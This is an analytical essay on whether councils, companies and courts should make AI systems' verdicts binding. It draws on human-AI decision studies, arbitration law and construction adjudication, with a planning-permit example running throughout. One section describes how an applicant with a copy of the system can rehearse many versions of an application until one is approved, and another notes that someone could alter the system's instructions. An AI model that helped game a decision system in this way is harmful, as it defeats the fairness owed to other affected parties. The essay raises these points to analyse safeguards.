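*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines a procedure that prevents this. A person and an AI each decide a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the decision stands. If not, a second person breaks the tie. The researchers simulated the procedure using ten existing datasets with over 41,000 human judgments, on subjects including skin cancer, deepfake videos and rearrest. It beat ordinary AI advice in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

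The explanation lies in the roughly 34 of every 100 cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. The AI was right in 21 of these and the person in 13. People who received the AI's answer as advice switched to it in only 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong, so they ended up right in about 17 or 18 of the 34 cases. Independent tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and rejected its answer in 47% of the cases where it was wrong, so they were right in about 21.

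On the same figures, someone who had to follow the AI's verdict would also be right in 21 of the 34 disagreements. So on average, following the AI is more accurate than treating its verdict as advice, and about as accurate as the tiebreak. But the results vary a good deal, and in some datasets people with advice did better than the AI alone.

It is possible to work out when a binding verdict should beat the tiebreak. Let h be the chance that each person is right and a the chance that the AI is, and suppose, as Berger and colleagues do in their simplified model, that all three judge independently. The procedure gives the right answer when at least two of the three are right, which has probability h² + 2ah(1 − h). The AI alone is right with probability a. Rearranging, the AI alone does better only if

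a/(1 − a) > (h/(1 − h))²

The AI's odds of being right must exceed the square of a person's odds. If planning officers are right 70% of the time, the AI has to be right about 84% of the time before the council should drop the officers. If officers are right 80% of the time, the AI has to be right about 94% of the time. An AI that is only a little better than the officers should not decide alone. In practice, however, people and AIs make some of the same errors. In the data, tiebreakers rejected wrong AI answers less than half the time, partly because cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. This overlap makes the second person less useful and reduces how accurate the AI must be before its verdict should be binding.

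The tiebreak also takes more human work. In the ten datasets, between 22% and 49% of cases needed a second person. A council with 200 disputed permits a year would need 44 to 98 second opinions on top of the 200 first ones. The tiebreak also fails if people are bad at the task. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time, hardly better than guessing, and under some conditions the tiebreak did worse than advice with explanations.

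There are easier ways to use people selectively. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues found that people and an AI together could outperform the AI alone when the AI chose which cases to hand to people, but not when people chose which cases to hand to the AI. This fits Himmelreich's suspicion that people are poor judges of which cases they need help with. It also suggests a form of binding he would presumably accept, in which the AI's verdict is binding except in cases it passes back to people.

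For that to work, the system needs to identify when it is likely to be wrong. The same ability makes advice better. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gave 110 people advice from AIs that differed in how well their stated confidence tracked their accuracy. Among AIs with the same 66% accuracy, those with more informative confidence led people to better final answers. So some failures of advice come from the adviser, and an institution should try improving the adviser before it gives up on overrides.

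### What people learn by talking to someone

The bail judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted under five minutes. The report included some facts that the algorithm didn't use, such as details of the charges, and the judges who beat the algorithm seem to have used such facts well. But judges had little chance to learn anything beyond the report, while college advisers have much more. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied an advising programme at Georgia State University in which an algorithm flagged students at risk and five specially trained advisers decided what to do. The university had randomly assigned 520 students to the programme and 517 to ordinary advising. After four years, the students in the programme had grades averaging 0.16 grade points higher, and after six years more of them had graduated.

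To test whether the advisers used information that an algorithm couldn't have had, the researchers checked whether students who received a particular intervention had different outcomes from other students with the same recorded characteristics. If so, the adviser may have been responding to something outside the records. By this test, advisers plausibly used such information to target about two-thirds of interventions. In their notes, they mentioned money problems, family circumstances and career plans, the kinds of things students bring up in meetings.

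Schechtman and colleagues acknowledge that passing the test is necessary for this kind of expertise but does not prove it. They had no access to the algorithm's past predictions, and they don't show that advisers would have beaten an algorithm that chose the interventions. Georgia State was the only one of eleven institutions in the trial where the programme had significant benefits. Still, the contrast with bail is useful, because human discretion has more to offer where people spend time finding things out, as the advisers did in 5,269 meetings.

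An officer who stands in the neighbour's kitchen on a December afternoon is more like an adviser than like a bail judge. The council could ask her to add what she sees to the file before the system decides. A binding arrangement would then keep much of the value of her override, but it would lose anything she can't put into words or doesn't realise is relevant until she sees the verdict.

### Keeping in June a promise made in January

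The argument from credibility starts from a different problem, which is that a council may know the right policy and still be unable to convince anybody that it will follow it. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan for the future is one the planner will want to abandon when the time comes. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, who set out the idea in 1977, illustrated it with houses on a flood plain. A government would do best if nobody built there, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences. But builders foresee that once the houses exist, the government will do better to protect them, so they build anyway.

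The same thing can happen on Mill Lane. Suppose the homeowner must spend $8,000 on drawings before she can apply. A third storey is worth $30,000 to her, and the system approves half of such applications. If its approvals stand, she gains $7,000 on average ($15,000 less the $8,000 for drawings), so she applies. The council would collect $6,000 in fees and property tax from a finished storey, so her application is worth $3,000 to it on average.

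Now suppose that the neighbour is a friend of the council's leader. In June, the system approves the storey, and the neighbour asks the council to override it. The councillors in the majority value pleasing him at $8,000, which is more than the $6,000 in revenue they would lose, so they override. The homeowner foresees this and never pays for the drawings. The council gets no revenue, and the neighbour has no verdict to complain about. In January, therefore, the council is $3,000 better off if it cannot override, even though overriding would look $2,000 better in June. Nobody's preferences change in between. A mere promise not to override won't persuade the homeowner, but a penalty of more than $2,000 for overriding would.

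This argument assumes much less about the AI than Himmelreich's does. It requires only that the councillors not decide once they know whom the verdict hurts, so a retired planner from another county would do just as well, and on these numbers a coin would too. The case for using an AI is that it is cheaper or faster than a retired planner, more accurate than a coin, and hard to influence socially. *Epistemic Deference to AI* notes that AI systems operate without the social and economic pressures that human experts face. But the people who choose the system and write its instructions do face them. A council that can't overturn a verdict may still be able, in the month before a friend applies, to change how much weight the system gives to daylight. Neutrality therefore requires the council to fix the system's version and instructions before it knows who will apply.

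A council that cares about the future, and whose overrides everyone can see, may keep its word to protect its reputation, even if it isn't bound. If one override would scare away even a single later applicant, the council loses an expected $3,000 to gain $2,000. Binding is more useful when an election is six weeks away, or when the council can easily pass off a favour as a special case.

Speed is another reason to make verdicts binding, since an instant recommendation saves little time if a committee then takes a month to consider it. But an interim-binding verdict, like an adjudicator's decision in a British construction dispute, takes effect as quickly as a final one, and a later body can still reconsider it. Speed is therefore a reason to let verdicts take effect early, but only a weak reason to make them final.

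### Does the AI decide better?

Researchers could measure the outcomes of hiring and bail decisions by counting months in the job and missed court dates. Many of the questions that institutions might put to an AI, such as whether a third storey on Mill Lane is "reasonable", can't be checked against an observable outcome.

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a simulated appeal in a war-crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's ruling agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy did not. The reverse was true of the judges, and Posner and Saran could not get the model to decide more like the judges by changing its instructions.

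Whether the model or the judges decided better depends on what judges are for. People who think judges should apply the law as it stands will prefer the model, while those who think experienced judges bend rules for good reasons will prefer the judges. Neither the experiment nor a more capable model can settle that disagreement. A council has to settle the equivalent question for permits before it can claim that a system decides them better than its officers.

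Consistency is easier to test. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme drew 500 hard questions from real cases and asked leading models of the time which party should win. When asked the same question repeatedly, the models sometimes chose different sides, even when set to minimize randomness. Those models are now well out of date, so their rates of inconsistency aren't a reliable guide to those of current models. But any council can easily repeat the test by running the same fifty files through its system twenty times each.

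Instability matters more when verdicts bind. If a system would approve a storey six times out of ten, an officer who receives its answer as advice can treat the case as a close one. Under a binding rule, the homeowner's result depends on a single run, and her neighbour may get the opposite result on the same facts. The council could run each file many times and take the majority answer. This would make the verdicts more consistent, but the majority answer could still be wrong. Human judges are inconsistent too, so the system should be compared with the officers it would replace by giving them the same fifty files.

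### One reason among others

Even if the AI is better, it doesn't obviously follow that people should stop thinking for themselves. Preemptionism holds that they should. The main case for it is the track-record argument, that if a system is reliably more accurate than you, mixing your own reasons with its answer can only make the result worse. *Epistemic Deference to AI* rejects this view. AI systems can miss things, and unlike a hesitant expert, they may give no sign of it. Someone who drops her own reasons for an answer that comes without any has no way to notice a mistake, and over time she may lose the skill to notice one.

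On the paper's total-evidence account, the officer should defer by default but hold back in four situations, all of which can arise in planning. The case may be of a kind that nobody has tested the system on, such as one involving a listed windmill. There may be evidence of a systematic fault, such as undervaluing daylight. A comparably reliable expert or system may disagree. Or the officer may have reasons that the system probably didn't consider, such as the withdrawn flood map for Weir Street.

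The total-evidence account is persuasive about what to believe, but as a rule for an institution it has a weakness in the fourth situation, because most people who override a system think they know something it doesn't. According to Angelova and colleagues, the weaker judges put too much weight on facts such as an out-of-state address, and they became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime. Those judges could have fully accepted the account and still decided as they did. To apply it, people have to tell good reasons from bad ones for overriding good advice, and most people in the override studies did this poorly.

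Someone besides the decision maker can check the other three situations, so a council could write them into its commitment as exceptions. It could allow the fourth only for new evidence that an outsider can verify.

Making individual verdicts binding still leaves room for people to oversee the system as a whole. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which people stop or change single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which they watch results over a longer period and retrain or redesign the system. The evidence on overrides concerns real-time oversight. Officers who are bad at correcting individual verdicts might still be good at noticing, over a year's files, that kitchens keep losing light.

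### When binding beats advice

Binding people to an AI's verdicts improves accuracy if the departures it prevents would have been wrong more often than right. Whether it is better overall also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In Berger and colleagues' figures, people with AI advice stuck with an answer different from the AI's in about 24 of every 100 cases, and they were wrong in 14 of those and right in 10. Binding them would have avoided 14 mistakes and caused 10. Advice would still have been better if following a wrong verdict did over 40% more harm than overriding a right one.

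A council can make the same count. For a year, officers would write down their own decisions before seeing the system's, then say whether they wanted to depart from the system's. Outside planners would judge the disagreements without knowing which decisions were the officers' and which were the system's. At the rates above, 200 permits would produce about 48 departures, too few to tell a success rate of 43% from one of 50%. They would be enough to show a pattern as lopsided as the bail judges', which is the kind that would justify binding on accuracy alone.

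Where the count is close, the council should keep its officers' discretion or improve the file if officers regularly learn things on site that don't reach the file. If the trouble is pressure from friends and donors, the council should bind itself even to a system no better than its officers, because it needs a decision that councillors can't reopen. Making overrides difficult instead of impossible may be enough for that.

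The council can also bind itself to a procedure that includes people. For example, an officer and the system could decide separately, with a planner from another county settling any disagreement, and the council could promise to accept the result. The homeowner could rely on that promise as much as on a promise to obey the AI, provided the councillors play no part in choosing the planner. Himmelreich's argument counts against this procedure only if the people in it are much worse than the system, by the margin that the squared odds describe.

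The terms can also differ by type of verdict. A homeowner wrongly refused permission for a third storey can apply again next year, but nobody can restore a demolished terrace. Because a wrong demolition does far more harm than a wrong delay, the council could make the system's refusals binding and treat its approvals of demolition as advice.

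## What does binding arbitration show about finality and appeal?

Arbitration is the closest private precedent for a promise to obey an AI system. The parties choose a private decider, or a method of choosing one, usually before a dispute arises, and a court then enforces the decision (the award) without rehearing the case. Because the court won't review whether the award is correct, the winner can rely on it, but the loser may be bound by a mistake.

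### What a court will look at

In the United States, the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 governs most commercial arbitration. The winner asks a court to confirm the award, which turns it into a judgment, and the loser can ask the court to set it aside. Section 10 of the Act, which OpenJurist's *9 USC 10* reproduces, gives four grounds for setting an award aside:

1. Somebody obtained the award by corruption, fraud or "undue means".
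2. An arbitrator was evidently partial or corrupt.
3. The arbitrators misbehaved in a way that harmed a party's rights, for instance by refusing to hear important evidence.
4. The arbitrators exceeded their powers, or used them so badly that they produced no final and definite award.

Under section 11, the court can also correct slips such as an obvious miscalculation.

The drywall subcontractor who claims $18,000 for extra work can have the award set aside if the arbitrator took a bribe from the contractor or refused to look at her signed change order, but not if he looked at it and misunderstood it. The grounds for setting aside an award cover a dishonest or unfair process but not an honest mistake.

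The New York Convention of 1958 does a similar job across borders. More than 170 countries have joined it, and their courts must enforce awards made in other countries unless an exception in Article V applies. Lexmea's *New York Convention* (1958) sets out these exceptions. The loser can resist enforcement by proving that the arbitration agreement was invalid, that he had no proper notice or chance to present his case, that the award went beyond the questions submitted, that the tribunal or its procedure was not what the parties had agreed, or that the award is not yet binding or has been set aside by a court in its home country. A court may also refuse on its own initiative if its law does not let arbitrators decide that kind of dispute or if enforcement would violate public policy. The guide for judges from the International Council for Commercial Arbitration (ICCA) describes these grounds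 as exhaustive and places the burden of proof on the party resisting enforcement. A refusal blocks the award only in that country, so the winner can still look for the loser's assets elsewhere.

### Why the parties can't add a court appeal

Some parties want the speed of arbitration but also want a court to review the award for legal errors. In *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the Federal Arbitration Act doesn't allow this, even if both sides agree to it in writing.

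The result looks harsh on the facts recounted in the opinion on FindLaw. Hall Street owned a factory site that Mattel had leased, and tests found a toxic solvent in the well water. The lease required the tenant to pay for any failure to follow environmental laws. The two companies agreed to arbitrate who should pay for the clean-up, and their agreement required the district court to overturn the award if the arbitrator got the law wrong. The arbitrator ruled for Mattel, reasoning that Oregon's drinking-water statute concerned human health and so was not an environmental law. The judge ruled that this was a legal error and sent the case back, and the arbitrator then ruled for Hall Street.

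The Supreme Court held that the Act gave the judge no power to review the award for legal error, whatever the parties had agreed. Under the Act, a court "must" confirm an award unless one of the listed grounds applies, and the majority read that word as leaving no flexibility. The listed grounds also concern extreme conduct such as fraud, which differs in kind from a mistake of law. And if parties could add full legal review, arbitration might become just the first stage of a lawsuit. Justice Stevens objected in dissent that Congress had passed the Act to make courts enforce arbitration agreements, and that the Court was using it to defeat a perfectly reasonable one.

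The majority admitted it did not know whether its ruling would drive parties away from arbitration. It also left open other routes to judicial review, including state law. Later that year, California's Supreme Court allowed parties to agree to review for legal error under the state's arbitration statute.

Parties who want an appeal under the federal Act therefore have to arrange for it to happen before the award becomes final. The American Arbitration Association has offered optional appellate rules since 2013. If both sides have agreed to the rules, the loser has 30 days to appeal to a panel of new arbitrators, usually three. The panel can correct material errors of law and clearly wrong findings of fact. The original award is not final during the appeal, so neither side can take it to court. The panel either adopts the award or substitutes its own, and a court can then review the result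 only on the usual narrow grounds.

A private appeal of this kind costs money and takes time, but it fills much of the gap that *Hall Street* left. It also suggests that an institution should write any appeal from an AI's verdict into the commitment itself. That appeal can review the merits, whereas a court may be able to look only for misconduct.

### How often courts reject awards

American law professors Childress, Coe, Drahozal and Rogers found 960 petitions to confirm, enforce or set aside international awards in federal court dockets for 2011 to 2019. They summarise the results in Wolters Kluwer's *Do National Courts Really Give Effect to 90% of All International Arbitral Awards?* Courts accepted a challenge under the Act or the Convention in only 5.7% of contested petitions, and in 3.3% of all petitions that reached a full result. Including petitions that failed for procedural reasons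 raises these figures to 14.6% and 8.0%.

Earlier studies reported more rejections, partly because they relied on commercial legal databases. Judges seldom write a long opinion when they confirm a routine award, so those databases miss many of these cases. For example, *Empirical Analysis of National Court Enforcement of International Commercial Arbitration Awards* (Alford and Baltag, 2022) used the Kluwer database for 504 set-aside actions and 553 enforcement actions in 74 jurisdictions. That database held opinions on fewer than 10% of the 960 American petitions.

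Low rejection rates show that arbitration delivers finality, but they do not measure how often arbitrators are right. A court that may not consider errors of law will confirm an award that contains one. Under that rule, the first award in *Hall Street*, which the district judge thought legally wrong, would have counted as a success. So if a council announced that courts had upheld 97% of its AI system's verdicts under similarly narrow review, residents would learn very little about the system's accuracy.

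### Pay now, argue later

British construction adjudication, the model for an interim-binding verdict, is less final than binding arbitration. The loser has to pay at once but can later have a court or arbitrator decide the whole dispute from scratch.

Few losers seem to take up that chance. Nazzini and Godhe (2024), in *2024 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom*, surveyed people who work on these disputes. When asked what share of adjudicated disputes had gone on to litigation or arbitration in the past year, 52% answered none and another 18% less than 5%. Only 2% put it above half. These are percentages of respondents, most of whom had worked on five cases or fewer, so they can't be turned into a share of disputes. But they fit with the procedure's popularity. Bodies that appoint adjudicators received a record 2,264 requests in the year to April 2024.

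A loser may leave a decision alone because it accepts that the decision was right, or because it thinks a lawsuit would cost more than the sum at stake. The survey also misses one way of correcting a decision. The most common type of claim was the "smash and grab", in which a contractor demands the full sum it has billed because the customer missed a deadline for disputing the bill. A customer who loses such a claim can pay and then start a second adjudication over what the work was worth. The second adjudication would not show up as litigation or arbitration, although the customer might get money back.

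Courts usually enforce an adjudicator's interim decision. Since October 2011, the specialist construction court has fully enforced 77% of the 219 decisions that led to a published judgment. It refused mainly where the adjudicator had no jurisdiction or had treated a party unfairly. Most cases in that court settle before judgment, so the 219 are probably harder than average.

Adjudications often take longer than the 28-day limit. Only 16% of respondents said they typically finish within 28 days, while 48% gave a range of 29 to 42 days. The parties can agree to extend the time, and complex cases often need an extension. An AI system could presumably meet the deadline every time, but the later hearing would still take as long as the people conducting it needed.

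Interim binding works well for payments because the winner can usually give the money back, but it works less well if the winner goes bankrupt. In the survey, 18% of respondents had taken part in an adjudication started by an insolvent party, and a losing party can ask the court to suspend payment because the winner is insolvent. Demolitions raise a similar problem for a council, since an owner could demolish a building the morning after approval and leave a tribunal nothing to decide. The council could therefore make a refusal binding immediately but stop an approval from taking effect until the time for challenging it had passed.

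### What binding pay awards do to bargaining

In "interest arbitration", an arbitrator writes the terms of a new contract when a union and an employer can't agree, whereas commercial arbitrators decide what an existing contract requires. New York has required interest arbitration for police officers and firefighters since 1974, because the law forbids them to strike. The requirement binds an elected government to an outsider's decision on how much public money to spend, so it matches the council more closely than a dispute between two companies does.

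Critics predicted two side effects. The "chilling" effect is that people bargain less seriously when a binding decision is available. Suppose a city offers its police a 2% raise, the union wants 6%, and both expect the arbitrator to split the difference at 4%. If the city raises its offer to 3%, the midpoint moves to 4.5%, so both sides do better by holding out. The "narcotic" effect is that parties become dependent on arbitration, and are more likely to use it again once they have used it. They get out of practice at making hard compromises, and they can blame the arbitrator for the result.

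The early evidence from New York supported the critics. After 1974, negotiations broke down more often, and more of them ended with an arbitrator than had reached the last stage of the old procedure. *The Long-Haul Effects of Interest Arbitration* (Kochan, Lipsky and colleagues, 2009) compared the first three years of arbitration with 1995–2007 and found that reliance on it had fallen sharply.

| | 1974–76 | 1995–2007 |
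|---|---|---|
| Police negotiations that reached an impasse | 74% | 40% |
| Firefighter negotiations that reached an impasse | 57% | 28% |
| Police contracts settled by an award | 31% | 9% |
| Firefighter contracts settled by an award | 26% | 7% |

Mediation or another voluntary method also resolved more than 70% of the later impasses, so the parties were evidently still bargaining. The later percentages are approximate because the researchers had to estimate how many contracts came up for negotiation each year. A flood had also destroyed most of the records for the years in between.

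Research from Ontario suggests otherwise. From 1984 to 1993, bargaining units under compulsory arbitration reached an impasse 8.7% to 21.7% more often than units that could strike, which suggests a chilling effect. Campolieti and Riddell (2019), in *Interest arbitration and the narcotic effect*, studied police, firefighter and hospital contracts from 1981 to 2012 and found a narcotic effect in all three sectors.

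The findings on dependence conflict less than they seem to. Kochan and colleagues measured how much arbitration a whole state used, while Campolieti and Riddell asked whether a union and employer were more likely to need it if they had needed it before. Use can fall across a state while a few places keep returning to arbitration. In New York, Buffalo went to arbitration with its police and firefighters nearly every time it negotiated after 1995. But the city was also short of money, so it may have needed an arbitrator each time without having become dependent on one.

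A fall in the number of awards doesn't show that arbitration matters less. The Empire Center's *Police and fire pay keep rising benefits sticky under arbitration* argues that New York officials agree to terms they would otherwise resist because they expect an arbitrator to impose something similar or worse. Kochan and colleagues found that negotiated and awarded pay rises in New York were similar. That fits the Empire Center's argument, but it would also happen if arbitrators copied what others had negotiated, as the law encourages them to do.

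Comparing states is a better test. In the 1990s, real police wages rose by 6.5% in New York and 5.9% in other states with compulsory arbitration, but by 8.8% in states that used only mediation or non-binding recommendations. After adjusting for other differences, Kochan and colleagues found no significant effect of arbitration on pay. The Empire Center may still be right about how officials bargain, but arbitration states don't seem to have been more generous than others.

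A binding AI system would likewise influence cases it never decides. The Mill Lane homeowner and her neighbour might settle their argument by setting the third storey back two metres. But if both know that the system approves full-width storeys, the homeowner has no reason to offer the setback. If they can't predict the verdict but expect it to be a compromise, each has a reason to start from an extreme position.

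The risk of dependence is probably greater with AI than with arbitrators. Pay arbitration in New York is slow and became slower over the years, so both sides have a practical reason to avoid it. They would not have that reason to avoid an AI verdict that arrives overnight and costs almost nothing.

### When the named decider disappears

For years, American lenders and retailers wrote contracts that sent customers' disputes to the National Arbitration Forum, a private company in Minnesota. In July 2009 the state's attorney general sued it, alleging that it had hidden its financial ties to the debt-collection industry. Within a week it agreed to stop taking consumer cases. The contracts that named it remained in force, and courts had to decide what a promise to obey the Forum's rulings meant once the Forum no longer took these cases.

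Section 5 of the Federal Arbitration Act allows a court to appoint an arbitrator if the parties' own method fails. Many judges asked whether the Forum had been "integral" to the agreement. If the parties had mainly wanted arbitration and the choice of the Forum was secondary, the court would appoint another arbitrator. If they had agreed to arbitrate only before the Forum, the promise to arbitrate failed and the customer could sue.

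Courts disagreed about similar contract wording. In *Khan v. Dell* (2012), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit found a computer buyer's contract ambiguous and ordered a substitute arbitrator. The Seventh Circuit did the same for a payday loan in *Green v. U.S. Cash Advance* (2013). In *Moss v. First Premier Bank* (2016), another payday loan case, the Second Circuit read the contract as a promise to arbitrate only before the Forum, so the borrower could go to court.

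An AI system is more likely to disappear than an arbitration company, since suppliers routinely withdraw old models. A commitment that names one version of a system will probably outlast that version. If the commitment does not say what happens then, a judge may have to guess whether the council wanted that particular system or just a fast and neutral decider. The council can avoid this by naming a fallback, such as a human planner from another county. A clause that automatically substitutes the supplier's next model would also work, but it would bind the council to a decider it had never examined.

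The Forum also shows why it matters who picks the decision-maker. Lenders had chosen it and regularly brought it cases, while most borrowers saw its name only in small print, if at all. The same imbalance would exist if the company that wrote the contract chose the AI system.

### One decider, thousands of cases

Arbitration spreads mistakes across many arbitrators. Meliniotis (2026) argues in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal* that human bias is "personal and variegated", and that each human decision maker must disclose conflicts and can be challenged. An AI tribunal, Meliniotis argues, risks being a single arbiter "replicated at scale".

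Suppose 200 planners each decide one disputed permit, and each has an independent 5% chance of getting it wrong. The council can expect about ten errors and is very unlikely to see more than 20. Now suppose one AI system decides all 200, with a 5% chance of a fault that spoils every verdict. The average is still ten errors, but the council will actually get either none or 200. It might reasonably accept ten scattered errors for the sake of finality, but accepting 200 would be much less reasonable. Most real faults would spoil only some of the verdicts, such as those on every basement flat but no loft conversion.

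The existing grounds for setting aside an award are badly suited to a fault that recurs across many awards. A court considers one award at a time, so it would probably miss a bias like the undervaluing of daylight. The pattern may also appear too late, because the Federal Arbitration Act gives the loser only three months to challenge an award. Evans (2026), in *The Silicon Arbiter*, proposes that if Congress authorises AI arbitration, it should add algorithmic malfunction, systematic bias and processing failures to the grounds, and let courts examine how the system works as well as the award.

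A shared fault has the advantage that people can find it and fix it everywhere at once. The council could correct its system, run all 200 files again and list the verdicts that change, whereas nobody could rerun the 200 planners to see which of them undervalued daylight. If the original verdicts are final, the council will know whom it has wronged but be unable to help them, unless its commitment allows it to reopen a whole class of cases together.

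### Trying the case on a copy

Lawyers study an arbitrator's past awards before they choose her, but they can't have her decide their case 20 times in private before the hearing. A developer with access to a copy of the council's AI system can do nearly the same by testing one building on it with different drawings, descriptions and supporting arguments, then filing whichever version wins.

Suppose the system should refuse a building, but each version of the application has a 5% chance of being approved. If the chances are independent, a developer who tries 20 versions has a 64% chance of finding at least one that passes (1 − 0.95²⁰), and one who tries 50 has a 92% chance. The real chances would be lower because the versions would resemble each other, but he can easily try more of them. An error rate the council measured on ordinary applications would therefore understate the error rate for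 applicants who test many versions before applying.

Narrow review would probably not help. A developer who tried different wordings without lying has not obviously committed fraud, and a court probably would not call his method "undue means". In a dispute between two well-funded companies, the advantage may cancel out because both can rehearse. The neighbour on Mill Lane, who may not know that a copy exists, is worse off.

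The council could restrict access to copies or keep part of the system's instructions secret, as an examiner keeps the questions secret until the exam. But that would also make it harder for residents to test the system for faults. The council could instead let anybody test last year's version. That would reveal many faults, but it would also help developers if this year's version were similar.

### Who answers for the award

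Meliniotis gives a deeper reason why the finality of arbitration might not carry over to AI verdicts. On this view, courts can enforce a decision without rehearing the case because a responsible person has made the decision and put their name to it. An AI system can't answer for a verdict in that sense, and treating its developer as the author would be a legal fiction. Meliniotis would therefore let courts enforce a settlement that the parties reach after reading an AI's opinion, because they have adopted the result as their own, but not a promise to accept whatever the AI decides. Evans similarly objects to an "accountability gap", in which the system can't be held responsible and its developers disclaim responsibility for particular outcomes.

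In practice, an arbitrator's responsibility is a weak safeguard. Arbitrators are rarely liable for their mistakes, and English courts will generally enforce an award without reasons if the parties agreed to this. Nazzini and Godhe's figures suggest that British adjudicators are also rarely held to account. Seven appointing bodies with formal complaints procedures handled 2,226 requests in a year and received 12 complaints. They upheld one, had not yet decided another, and removed nobody. This may be partly because the adjudicators were good, and bad ones may quietly stop getting appointments. But if finality depended mainly on the power to hold the decider to account, people would probably use that power more often.

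Responsibility matters more for what a court can check. Narrow review makes sense if the main dangers, apart from honest error, are bribery, bias and refusal to listen, the human failings that section 10 lists. Nobody can bribe an AI system, but somebody could change its instructions, feed it a false document or replace it with a cheaper version. Some of this might count as fraud, but an accidental change would not, and it could affect just as many people.

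Wrongdoing is also harder to prove when an AI system gives the verdict. A homeowner who suspects that an arbitrator is the developer's former business partner can search company records and ask for disclosure. But if she suspects that somebody altered the system's instructions in the week before her verdict, the evidence is in logs that the council and its supplier control.

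## Would courts and public law uphold a promise to obey an AI?

Two companies that agree to obey an AI system have probably made a binding contract, but it is unsettled whether an American court would enforce the system's decision as an arbitration award. A public authority has less freedom than a company because its power to grant or refuse a permit usually comes from a statute, and it can't agree to give up a decision that the legislature told it to make.

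### What "arbitrator" meant in 1925

Suppose the drywall subcontractor and the general contractor agree that an AI system will settle their payment disputes, with no human arbitrator to review or sign the result. The system awards the subcontractor $18,000, the general contractor refuses to pay, and the subcontractor asks a court to confirm the award under the Federal Arbitration Act. Evans (2026), in *The Silicon Arbiter*, argues that the court would have to refuse, despite the agreement.

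The Act does not define "arbitrator". In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a statute keeps the meaning it had when Congress enacted it, so Evans turns to dictionaries of the time. Black's Law Dictionary of 1910 defined an arbitrator as "a private, disinterested person" whom the parties choose to hear them and give judgment. Webster's definition of 1913 also began with "a person". Section 7 of the Act lets arbitrators summon a witness to "attend before them", which fits a human arbitrator better than a program. Federal statutes often count corporations as persons, but Evans replies that a corporation can decide only through the people who work for it.

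Evans's other main argument is that the grounds for setting an award aside, such as corruption, partiality and misconduct, require somebody capable of wrongdoing. He thinks that if an AI system invented a precedent, or treated one class of claimants unfairly because of its training data, no ground would apply and the loser would have no remedy. He calls this the "vacatur gap".

The gap is real for systematic bias, but it is narrower than Evans suggests. A court could still set aside an award that the contractor obtained with a forged exhibit, because the contractor, not the system, committed the fraud. It could also ask whether the system had decided a question that nobody put to it. And courts already cannot review a human arbitrator's honest mistake. Evans also cites section 9 as requiring arbitrators to sign their awards, but it does not. The signature rule is in section 7 and applies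 to witness summonses.

The remaining evidence, the dictionaries, shows that everyone in 1925 took arbitrators to be people, but not that Congress meant to exclude anything else, since there was nothing else to exclude. Still, a court that reads statutes as the Supreme Court now does could well find the dictionaries sufficient.

Letters Blogatory's *The Robot Arbitrator Can't Issue Confirmable Awards* reaches the same conclusion more cautiously. Its author, who began work on the subject with Evans, takes no position on whether machines can exercise judgment, because the question is too disputed. The text of section 9 refers to an award "made pursuant to the arbitration" and never uses the word "arbitrator", so he first argues from the section's title and the rest of the Act that an arbitration needs an arbitrator, and then that the arbitrator must be human. He is not confident that courts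 would agree, because they have sometimes stretched other rules to respect what the parties to an arbitration agreed.

### The case from party autonomy

Szalai (2025), in *Stranger Disputes*, concludes that the history, policy and text of the Federal Arbitration Act support the use of AI arbitrators, and that their awards should be final and binding. Merchants' organisations had campaigned for the Act because they wanted quick, cheap ways to settle disputes, and Congress left "arbitration" undefined. On this view, the parties' freedom to choose their own procedure includes the freedom to choose a machine as arbitrator. Broyde and Mei (2024), in *Don't Kill the Baby!*, also argue that the Act lets parties choose AI arbitration by contract.

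Evans responds by citing *Hall Street*, in which the Supreme Court refused to let parties add grounds for judicial review of an award. He argues that if parties can't rewrite that part of the Act, they can't redefine "arbitrator" either. But *Hall Street* concerned what a court may do after an award, and the Act leaves the choice of arbitrator largely to the parties. Section 5 requires courts to follow the appointment method in the agreement. The case therefore supports Evans only if he has already shown that the statutory definition requires an arbitrator to be human, rather than leaving that for the parties to decide.

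Szalai's side also needs a limit on which decisions courts should confirm. Evans points out that two people may agree to settle a dispute by tossing a coin or consulting an astrologer, but nobody thinks a court should confirm the result as an award. A defender of AI arbitration could reply that an AI system, unlike a coin, can take in both sides' documents and give reasons. The test would then be whether the decider considers the parties' cases, which is workable but isn't in the Act's text.

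Szalai considers AI arbitration unsuitable for consumer and workplace disputes, even though the Act would allow it, and he warns that companies could easily redraft their standard contracts to require it. A ruling that helped the subcontractor, who negotiated her contract, might therefore also bind phone customers to terms they never read.

Federal courts may be slow to rule on this question, and state courts may well get it first. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a consumer accused a human arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide his case. According to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, a federal court in California dismissed the petition in December 2025 without ruling on that accusation, because the case raised no issue of federal law and fell short of the $75,000 minimum for disputes between citizens of different states. The subcontractor's $18,000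 claim would also fall short, as would any claim within the $25,000 limit that the American Arbitration Association had set for its AI Arbitrator in May.

### A decision that binds only as a contract

Even if Evans is right, the subcontractor could still sue the contractor for breaking his promise to pay whatever the system decided. Evans accepts that parties may validly agree to obey an AI system and that the agreement creates a contractual obligation.

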